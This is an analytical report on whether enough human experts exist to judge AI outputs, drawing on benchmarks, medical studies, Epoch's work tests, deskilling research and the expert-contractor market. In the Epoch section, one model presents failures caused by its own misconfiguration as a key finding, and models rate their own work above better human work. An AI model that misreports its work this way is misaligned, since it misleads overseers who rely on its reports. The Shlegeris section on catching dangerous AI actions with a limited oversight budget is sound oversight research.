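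How much expertise helps also depends on how fine a distinction the evaluator has to draw. A study by Casadevall and colleagues, described in Lab Manager's *Researchers*, looked at NIH grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%. The best-scored projects were hardly more likely to become highly cited than those near the 20% line. Reviewers could tell the top fifth from the bottom half, but they could not tell excellent projects from very good ones. Better experts might have done better, or the outcomes may have been unpredictable. If the outcomes were unpredictable, a stricter hiring requirement would shrink the pool of evaluators without improving their judgements.

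None of these studies measured how many people could have reviewed the proposals, or whether that number was changing. Journals record how many invitations it takes to find a referee, but people decline for many reasons, and those who accept can't necessarily find the errors. No one seems to have compiled long-run data on the supply of people who can judge research correctly, like the data Jones compiled on inventors.

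### Questions that only specialists could answer

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that Rein and co-authors published to test AI systems. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions so that a web search would help little. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after a correction for problems the experts identified afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

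Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. With half an hour of research, clever outsiders scored about nine percentage points higher. This is the clearest available evidence that, on some tasks, general ability and a search engine do not replace training.

AI systems' scores on GPQA are now mostly of historical interest. When the test came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. Leading models have scored above 90% on that subset since late 2025. The 65% that experts scored on the full set is not directly comparable with these scores, because the subset contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

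Still, the human scores show what happens when an evaluator judges an answer by solving the problem and comparing results. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, an expert answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 36% of the questions, and the model will be right in three quarters of those disagreements. An expert who rejects every answer that differs from their own will therefore mostly reject correct ones.

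An evaluator can do better by checking the model's reasoning for a false step. That is a different skill from answering the question, and the GPQA scores do not measure it.

### Physicians and the models that outscore them

The same problem arises in medicine, where models overtook physicians on several tests between 2024 and 2026, including OpenAI's HealthBench. Its conversations are meant to be realistic and cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, and physicians wrote the grading criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains that an AI grader checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

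OpenAI also had physicians write answers, either from scratch or by editing a model's answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians working from scratch scored lowest, but that physicians' edits improved answers from September 2024 models. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with April 2025 models, the edits no longer raised the scores.

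Editing an answer is close to judging it, since the physician has to notice what is wrong or missing before fixing it. If physicians cannot improve a model's answer, they may not be able to see its faults, which is more worrying than the fact that models write better answers.

But there are other ways to read the result. Physicians don't normally write chat-style replies, as OpenAI acknowledged, and a model can easily produce a long answer that covers every point on a list. An average score can also hide the edits that matter most. If physicians fix the one answer in fifty that is dangerous, raising its score from 0 to 0.6, and leave the rest alone, the average rises by only 0.012.

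Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria on which the April 2025 models score higher than physicians. Given time to think about what a good reply to a particular patient should contain, they could describe a better answer than the ones they wrote themselves.

Microsoft found a larger gap on a harder task. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system uses AI models to simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue about them and choose which tests to order. Microsoft compared it with generalist physicians on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each participant had to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis.

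The system was right in 83% of the hard cases. Physicians who could use textbooks and web searches were right in 36%, and physicians without them in 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Looking things up raised the physicians' accuracy on the hard cases by more than half, so an evaluator with a search engine may need less training than one without. The GPQA results suggest, however, that the benefit varies a lot by subject.

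In a Korean article for iNews24, Park (2026) relays TechCrunch's objection that the study tested internists and general practitioners, although specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult. A fair test of the best available human judgement would have sent each case to the right specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would have happened to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

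### Why a worse producer can still be a useful judge

A physician who diagnoses 36% of cases correctly may still be able to check a system that diagnoses 83% correctly, because recognising a diagnosis is easier than thinking of it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may see at once that it explains all of the patient's symptoms, or that one test result rules it out.

An evaluator's usefulness depends on two rates. Let $a$ be the share of right answers that the evaluator approves, $b$ the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves, and $p$ the share of answers that are right to begin with. Among the approved answers, the odds of being right are

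$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{a}{b}$$

The formula does not include how often the evaluator can produce a right answer themselves, which may influence $a$ and $b$ but does not determine them. If an evaluator is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one, the approved answers are more reliable than the system's answers overall.

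For example, let $p$ be 83%, and suppose the physician approves 90% of right diagnoses and 40% of wrong ones. About 92% of the approved diagnoses will then be right. Wrong diagnoses reach patients in 7% of all cases instead of 17%, even though this physician catches only six wrong diagnoses in ten and might diagnose poorly alone.

However, the physician in this example rejects about 19% of all the diagnoses, and nearly half of those were right. These mistakes are tolerable if rejection leads to another test or a second opinion, but harmful if the physician substitutes their own diagnosis, which is usually wrong in such cases. An evaluator may therefore know enough to flag a possible error but not enough to overrule the system.

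None of this proves that physicians are good judges of MAI-DxO. They might approve nearly everything, in which case $a$ and $b$ would be almost equal and their approval would mean almost nothing. The comparison of diagnoses doesn't rule this out, because Microsoft measured how well physicians produce diagnoses, not how well they judge them. To measure $a$ and $b$, someone has to show physicians right and wrong diagnoses from the system and record which ones they approve.

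### Staff who could still fail every output

Human judges were still well ahead of the models they assessed at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and scored the results against the requirements Epoch sets for its own employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had handed it in.

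A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of those two. Staff graded the work by hand, and no model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so letting them grade themselves would have given Epoch a misleading result.

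One of the flaws shows what kind of knowledge the graders needed. In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who has run such experiments would suspect the limit straight away, but a reader who saw only the polished write-up might well believe the finding.

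In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to imitate and still produced a chart with too much information. Noticing this requires a sense of how much Epoch's readers can absorb, but no advanced training. For both tasks, experience of the particular job probably mattered more than academic qualifications. That helps with recruiting evaluators, because a person can gain such experience in months, but it also means that the pool for a given task may consist largely of people who already do it.

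The two sets of results do not contradict the medical ones, because Epoch's staff could still do the tasks better than the models, while physicians could not, at least by the measures OpenAI and Microsoft used. Epoch's staff found enough flaws to fail each output, but that is little evidence of how often they would miss the only flaw in an otherwise excellent one.

This is already starting to happen at Epoch. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this work. Whoever checks those charts now has to find an occasional mistake among many good charts, rather than grade obvious failures.

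### Setting the requirement

A sensible first step is to establish what the judgement is for, since deciding which of two answers is better for training a model is different from approving a treatment. The person in charge should then write down which mistakes would matter and what share of approved outputs may contain one. Without such a limit, no one can say that an evaluator knows enough.

The next step is to look for parts of the output that can be checked without an expert. Anyone may be able to confirm the answer to a calculation, a program can be run against tests, and software can check every step of a formal proof. For the remaining parts, it helps to list the system's past failures and ask what a person would have needed to know to notice each one. Epoch's missing answers suggest a need for someone who has run experiments on AI models, and the leaky password check suggests a need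 for a security specialist. This gives a first guess at the expertise required, which may be too high or too low.

A small trial can test the guess. It scores evaluators on a set of outputs that have a ground truth, meaning an answer accepted as correct. In medicine, the ground truth might come from a biopsy or from what later happened to the patient. In other fields, a panel with plenty of time might agree on it, or an expert might insert mistakes into correct work. Inserted mistakes are convenient but may be easier to spot than the system's own, so the set should include real failures wherever possible.

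RAND, a US research organisation, used a similar design to test AI graders. It compared five ways of having a language model apply a rubric, using four sets of answers that experts had already graded. The same approach works for people. A trial on medical answers might have final-year medical students, general practitioners and specialists judge the same outputs. They should have the time limit and reference materials they would have on the job, since a generalist who judges well with unlimited time may do badly with three minutes.

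Evaluators should also record their judgements before they see anyone else's. In the experiments described in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 research projects and then saw other reviewers' scores. They were more likely to lower their score after seeing critical scores than to raise it after seeing favourable ones. If evaluators in the trial confer first, one harsh colleague can make the group look stricter than its members are.

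The results give the approval rates for right and wrong outputs at each level of expertise. The figures below are invented to show the calculation, again for a system that is right 83% of the time.

| Evaluators | Right outputs approved ($a$) | Wrong outputs approved ($b$) | Approved outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| General practitioners | 90% | 40% | 92% |
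| Specialists | 95% | 10% | 98% |

If 90% reliability is enough, general practitioners can make the judgement and there is no need to take up specialists' time, but only the specialists are reliable enough when the task requires 97%. The students agree with the specialists on almost all of the right answers, so they would seem competent in a trial with few wrong ones. But their approval adds only about two percentage points to the system's own reliability.

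For that reason the trial should contain more wrong outputs than the system normally produces. Even so, a small trial gives only a rough estimate. If specialists approve 4 of 40 wrong outputs, their true rate of approving wrong outputs could plausibly be from about 4% to 23%. At 23%, only about 95% of the outputs they approve would be right, short of the 97% target. People also tend to look harder when mistakes are common, so evaluators will probably miss more on the job than they did in the trial. It is safer to choose a level of expertise that exceeds the target by some margin in the trial.

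If even specialists fail at a judgement, requiring more qualifications won't help. The person in charge then has to change the task, for example by giving evaluators more time or a narrower question, or stop treating their approval as a safeguard.

The result holds only for the system that produced the outputs. Further training can make wrong outputs harder to recognise, as it did with the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which raises $b$ for the same people. A new version of a system therefore needs a new trial, using outputs that include that version's own mistakes.

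## Estimating how many people qualify, now and later

Once a trial has shown what expertise a judgement needs, the person staffing the work has to find out how many people have it. A rough estimate takes five figures:

$$C = \frac{N \times r \times s \times h}{t}$$

The pool of qualified reviewers can judge $C = Nrsh/t$ outputs a year. Here $N$ is the number of people in the field, $r$ is the share whose specialty covers the output, and $s$ is the share of those specialists who are available and independent of the developer. Each of them can give $h$ hours a year, and one judgement takes $t$ reviewer-hours.

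The figures below are illustrative. They describe a medium-sized research field whose members have to referee long papers by an AI system.

| Step | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the field ($N$) | 5,000 | 5,000 people |
| Specialty reaches the output ($r$) | 2% | 100 people |
| Available and independent ($s$) | 20% | 20 people |
| Hours each can give a year ($h$) | 100 | 2,000 hours |
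| Reviewer-hours per output ($t$) | 80 | 25 outputs a year |

At twenty-five outputs a year, or about one every two weeks, this pool would need more than a year and a half to review the 39 attempted proofs from First Proof's second round.

### Where the figures come from

Journals and professional registers give a fair idea of how many people work in a field. A trial like the one in the previous section can supply $r$ and $t$ if the participants come from across the field, though volunteers are probably better than average. The best way to estimate $s$ is to send real invitations, because people who say in a survey that they would help may turn out to be busy.

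Measuring $s$ across the whole field overstates the pool, because the researchers who know the most about a topic that interests AI developers are also the most likely to work for one. If 20% of the field is available but only 5% of the 100 people within reach are, the pool has 5 members instead of 20 and can judge about six outputs a year.

Even a careful estimate will be rough. Suppose $N$ is accurate but each of the other four figures could plausibly be twice or half the true value. If the errors are independent, the pool's capacity could be anywhere from about 6 to 100 outputs a year. That estimate is still precise enough to show that the pool cannot supply 2,000 judgements a year.

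A second method can show that a guess is wrong. Two well-connected experts separately list everyone they would trust to make the judgement. Suppose one lists 20 people, the other lists 15, and six people are on both lists. The first list then contains 40% of the people on the second. If it also contains 40% of all qualified people, there are about 50 of them. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate tends to be too low, because both experts will remember the famous people and forget the obscure ones.

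Reviewing some outputs requires more than one specialty. If 2% of the field has each specialty and the specialties are unrelated, about two people in a field of 5,000 have any given pair. For three specialties, the expected number is $5{,}000 \times 0.02^3 = 0.04$, so there is only about a 4% chance that even one such person exists, and that person might not be available.

Real specialties are often related, which can greatly change the estimate. If a fifth of the people with the first specialty also had the second, and a fifth of those had the third, the expected number would be 4 instead of 0.04. An estimate for work that spans several specialties should therefore start from people's actual publications or job histories rather than from multiplying percentages.

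### How fast the pool thins as the bar rises

The 2% in the example combines two requirements, knowing the right subject and being good enough at it. The second can shrink the pool very quickly. Suppose that ability in a profession follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights. About two thirds of people then fall within one standard deviation of the average, and the number above a bar $z$ standard deviations higher than the average is

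$$N\,(1 - \Phi(z))$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $z$. The table applies this to a profession of one million people. The last column shows what would happen if everyone's ability fell by a fifth of a standard deviation while the bar stayed where it was.

| Bar, in standard deviations above the average | People above the bar | After everyone loses 0.2 standard deviations |
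|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 13,900 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 690 |
| 4 | 32 | 13 |

Raising the bar from two standard deviations to three leaves one in 17 of those who qualified, and raising it from three to four leaves one in 43. The 32 people above four standard deviations would have different specialties, so if the profession had 50 specialties of equal size, probably fewer than half would have anyone that good.

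The higher the bar, the more a small change in average ability affects the number of people who qualify, in proportional terms. A drop of 0.2 standard deviations would be hard to notice in everyday work, but it would remove about two fifths of the people above the lowest of these bars and more than half of those above the highest. An equal gain from better training would have a similarly large effect in the other direction.

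No one has shown that the ability to judge AI output follows a bell curve, and it may not. Expertise is largely learned, and experts who seek out hard problems learn more than their colleagues, so there may be more exceptional people than a normal distribution predicts. The exact figures for three and four standard deviations are therefore unreliable. But under most plausible distributions, only a small fraction of the people who can judge hard outputs can judge the hardest ones.

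### Projecting the pool forward

Suppose AI systems now produce the 25 outputs a year that the example pool can judge. Specialisation among Jones's inventors rose by about 6% a decade. If the same rise over the next decade cuts $r$ by the same proportion, the pool's capacity will fall to about 23.5 outputs a year.

Jones's figure measured how seldom lone inventors changed field, so this is a loose use of it, but the conclusion would hold even if the figure were badly wrong. If reach shrank five times as fast, the pool could still judge 17 or 18 outputs a year after a decade. If the field grew by 0.6% a year, the new members would make up for the 6% loss.

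Now suppose the output doubles every year. After one year there are 50 outputs, and the pool can judge only half of them. After ten years there are 25,600, and it can judge fewer than one in a thousand. Even a pool with ten times the capacity it needs today would fall behind in a little over three years.

Yearly doubling is an assumption, and it won't hold for every kind of work. But AI's share of some work is already large. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026. "Led" means the model did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result.

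AI can also raise the difficulty of the work much faster than the burden of knowledge does. If models produced work that only people at least three standard deviations above average could judge, where two had been enough, the pool would shrink by 94%. That decline might take a few years, whereas at Jones's rate of 6% a decade it would take more than four centuries.

The historical trend helps explain why each expert can judge so little, but it is too slow to cause a sudden shortage. If there are too few evaluators within a few years, it will be because the volume or difficulty of AI's work grew too quickly.

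### Fewer and more expensive judgements

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks that people who discuss scalable oversight dwell too much on work that humans could never understand. He considers it more central to handle cases where people could eventually understand any one of an AI system's actions, but don't have time to understand them all. In those cases, a better oversight method is one that produces judgements of the same quality in less human time.

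Although Shlegeris grants that an action could be too subtle to catch on any budget, he expects the first AI systems that pose serious risks to be not that much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would go unnoticed if the developer spent the whole project's budget on checking it, but he thinks it could easily go unnoticed with a realistic budget for each action.

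In the example, the pool has 2,000 hours a year, enough to cover 25 judgements of 80 hours or 2,000 judgements of one hour. People usually assume that training needs the larger number, but Shlegeris suggests that this may change if larger models learn more from each judgement. A developer might then do best with far fewer judgements, each taking much longer than today's.

Allowing more time for each judgement can also enlarge the pool, since a mathematician with a spare month can learn some of a neighbouring subject. Suppose that doubling the time from 80 to 160 hours raises the share of the field able to judge an output from 2% to 4%. The pool then has 40 available people and 4,000 hours a year, but each judgement takes twice as long, so the pool can still judge 25 outputs a year. Beyond that point, more time is worth spending only if it also makes the judgements better.

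The argument is less helpful when someone has to approve each output before use, because evaluators can infer little about one paper from having carefully judged another. At best, they can then check a random sample. If 10% of a system's outputs contain a serious flaw, and the evaluators never miss one, 25 random checks have a 93% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are flawed, the chance is 22%. Sampling can therefore show that a system is often wrong, but it is unlikely to catch a rare flaw that could lead to disaster.

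Delay is another problem. Two referees can spend a week on a paper if the paper can wait, but an AI agent that needs permission for its next step would sit idle all week. Shlegeris's argument still seems right about most current oversight, where experts can understand the work but lack the time. It is less reassuring about outputs near the top of the ability table, where the next person down may not be able to judge the work in any amount of time.

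### New entrants

A forecast also has to allow for people joining and leaving the field. Computing is a natural place to look for a decline because AI already does much of the work. In autumn 2026, US enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Enrolment in health subjects rose at all three levels. The centre will publish final figures in January.

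Students may be avoiding computing because of AI, but they also have other worries. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions the cost of study and limits on federal loans for graduate students. These pressures can help explain why master's enrolment in all subjects fell by 3.7%, but not why undergraduates left computing while enrolment in health grew.

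The decline also follows a boom. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell by 17% in a year to 555, still almost twice the 2015 figure. At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 seniors are majoring in computer science, compared with 34 juniors. Bensen (2026) reports that Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of almost 14%.

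A fall in student numbers shrinks the pool of experts slowly. Suppose careers last 30 years and a thirtieth of the workforce is new each year. If the number of entrants drops by 12% and stays there, the workforce will be about 4% smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Even if the number of entrants fell by 12% every year for a decade, the workforce would end up only about 16% smaller. These effects would begin several years after student numbers fell, because students need time to train.

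The students who leave may not be the ones who would have become top evaluators. A doctorate is the usual route to judging research, and doctoral enrolment fell by only 0.5% across all subjects, although the centre's headline figures do not list computing doctorates separately.

### Entry-level jobs

A degree alone doesn't qualify someone as an evaluator. For example, having run similar experiments helped in spotting the faulty pilot experiment at Epoch, and people usually get that experience in a junior job.

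In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), three Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

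The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the gap for young people arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left. If the missing 19% never enter these occupations, the workforce would be about 6% smaller after ten years, by the same arithmetic as before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and some differences began before ChatGPT. Other findings point towards AI as a cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs, and appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with tasks.

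Other researchers disagree about whether young workers have suffered more than older ones. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes two studies. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mostly because of slower hiring. Iscenko and Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. They suspect that a general hiring slowdown explains some of the apparent harm to young people.

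In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a rise in unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. They found no significant increase compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change this result.

This result may be compatible with the payroll data. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed but is not learning to judge software. The number of young people in the relevant occupation is therefore more useful than the unemployment rate for predicting the supply of evaluators.

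The job market looks far worse in some countries. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that advertisements for information technology jobs in South Korea fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4% of them were for beginners. The country's leading technology companies used to hire a group of new engineers each year but have largely stopped. According to the paper, it is hard to show how much of this is due to AI.

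### Whether using AI erodes skill

People already in the pool might also lose their skills. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics, which introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

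Before they started using the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less focused and less motivated without it.

However, the clinics also changed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found earlier without it. That is odd if the tool helps and the patients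 were the same, although Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex.

In a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of a similar tool. They recorded 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. None of these changes was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a modest loss of skill, but probably not with one as large as the Polish estimate.

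The Norwegian trial deserves more weight, because Pedersen and colleagues planned it in advance to answer this question and collected more data. It used a different AI tool and a different measure of success, so it isn't an exact replication. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Experienced doctors may lose some skill by using AI, but nobody has yet shown this convincingly.

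### Learning a subject with AI at hand

The evidence about beginners is a little stronger because it includes a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and a random half could ask an AI assistant for help. All then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

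The group with AI scored about four points lower, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an evaluator most needs. The group without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone.

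Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four participants who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39%. Four others repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Twelve people asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked better questions may already have been better learners.

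The experiment also gave people little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told everyone to work as fast as possible, whereas a new employee expects to need the library again next week. A quiz right after a 35-minute session also can't show what years of working with AI would do. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with newer tools that write code without waiting for questions.

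Several studies suggest instead that AI speeds up learning. When people use it for customer support, consulting, legal questions and writing, the least experienced tend to benefit most. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) argues that a good AI assistant makes the early stages of an analyst's job easier to learn, because it gives new analysts immediate access to examples and explanations that used to take months to pick up.

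But a beginner who works faster with AI has not necessarily learned more. In two studies that Shen and Tamkin cite, people did better at writing or data analysis with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they worked without it. An evaluator who needs an AI system to judge an output is of limited use as a check on AI systems.

There is some evidence of lasting learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, examined the later, independent work of six colonoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI performed better. With only six people, one or two talented trainees might explain the difference. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% suggests learning, but almost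 all of it disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients and doctors.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

AI might also teach experts things that no person knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess better than any human. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that guided its moves, and kept those that contained something absent from human games and that another AI program could learn to use. They then picked positions that illustrated each pattern.

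Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each grandmaster saw only 12 or 16 positions per round, so the smallest of these gains was one more correct answer, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

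Some of the new moves went against habits that strong players learn early. In one position, AlphaZero's move prepared to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage rather than an immediate attack. In another, its plan was to advance a pawn that was sheltering its own king. One grandmaster missed the program's idea in all four positions of one type before the lesson, then found it in two of the four new ones afterwards. Another idea was to accept a loss of material to gain space. A grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a position of this type before the lesson but missed it in a similar one afterwards.

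Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so the second set of positions may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have improved through practice alone. The players were among the best in the world, and an ordinary professional might have learned nothing. Still, the result is encouraging because it suggests experts can follow at least some of the reasoning of a program that far outplays them.

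If this method taught evaluators to agree with an AI system, they would also learn its mistakes and would then be likely to approve them. This risk hardly arises in chess, where the grandmasters got a point for choosing AlphaZero's move, because AlphaZero is so strong that agreeing with it is a good sign. To reduce this risk, the system that teaches evaluators should be different from the one they will judge, and the final test should use answers that people have confirmed by other means.

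## Recruiting, paying and vetting expert evaluators

Most people who could judge an AI system's work already have jobs, so someone has to find them, make the work worth their time and verify their expertise. AI developers now leave much of this to intermediary firms, which recruit professionals, give them tasks and sell the results. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among these firms. Their recruits include professionals facing layoffs, writers short of work, people with full-time jobs who want a second income, and new graduates with advanced degrees.

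### The market for experts in 2026

Recruiters often look for people with very specific skills or knowledge. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) mentions Mercor adverts for a voice actor who could play a customer-service role in fluent Hebrew, a physicist specialising in general relativity, and a physician who knew the Rwandan primary care system.

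Experts usually do more than choose the better of two answers. They write problems that the current model gets wrong, each with an ideal answer and a rubric. Some correct a model's output or review other contractors' work. Mathematicians annotate formal proofs and lawyers mark up briefs. Other professionals play the clients and employees of an invented company so that developers can train an AI agent on a whole job.

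Mercor says it pays experts $91 an hour on average and more than $4 million a day in total. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that 30,000 contractors share this money. If all three figures are right, the average contractor works about an hour and a half a day, and together they supply only as many hours as about 7,700 people working 40 hours a week.

The daily total seems high compared with Mercor's revenue. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, or about $3.4 million a day. Sacra, a private-company research firm, puts the contractors' share at 60% to 70%, which would be $2.0 to $2.4 million a day. Mercor's claim could still be true if its business was much larger by the summer than in the winter, which is plausible because its revenue in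 those six months was 70% higher than in all of 2025.

Hourly pay varies widely. The rates below come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and three job adverts: a 2025 advert on the job site Rise, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* and Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*. They also come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the trade union Communications Workers of America.

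| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | $400 |
| Radiologist | $175 to $400 |
| Geophysicist specialising in mineral exploration | $80 to $90 |
| Generalist with some postgraduate study, or a degree and experience | $50 to $60 |
| Median in the union's survey | $15 |

A few people earn as much as $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

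The lawyer in the table earns more than four times as much as the mineral exploration geophysicist, although there must be far fewer such geophysicists than lawyers. Pay depends on what experts could earn elsewhere and how much developers want their field, as well as on how rare they are. It also varies by intermediary. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers 3,988 roles with stated pay on 4 December 2026. In its category for law, medicine and finance, the median rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The category mixes very different jobs, so differences in the work probably explain part of this gap.

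### Why useful test questions may get more expensive

Developers also need experts to write tests, and tests wear out. If two AI systems both answer a question correctly every time, it can't show which is better, and neither can a question that both always get wrong. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this as a formula for the discriminating power of question $j$:

$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c_t)\,(1 - z_j)$$

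Here $\theta_j$ is the question's difficulty and $c_t$ is the ability of the leading models at time $t$. The function $\phi$ is largest when the two are equal and falls as the gap between them grows. $z_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well models or their developers already know the question, for example because it appeared in training data. The validity of the whole test is the sum of these values, weighted by how much each question matters.

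Suppose $\phi$ follows a bell curve that equals 1 when difficulty matches ability, 0.61 when they are one unit apart and 0.14 when they are two units apart. A secret question written for today's models has a power of 1. Once the models improve by two units, its power falls to 0.14, or to 0.07 if it has also half leaked. Even with no leaks, a hundred such questions would then separate the leading models only about as well as 14 new questions matched to those models' ability.

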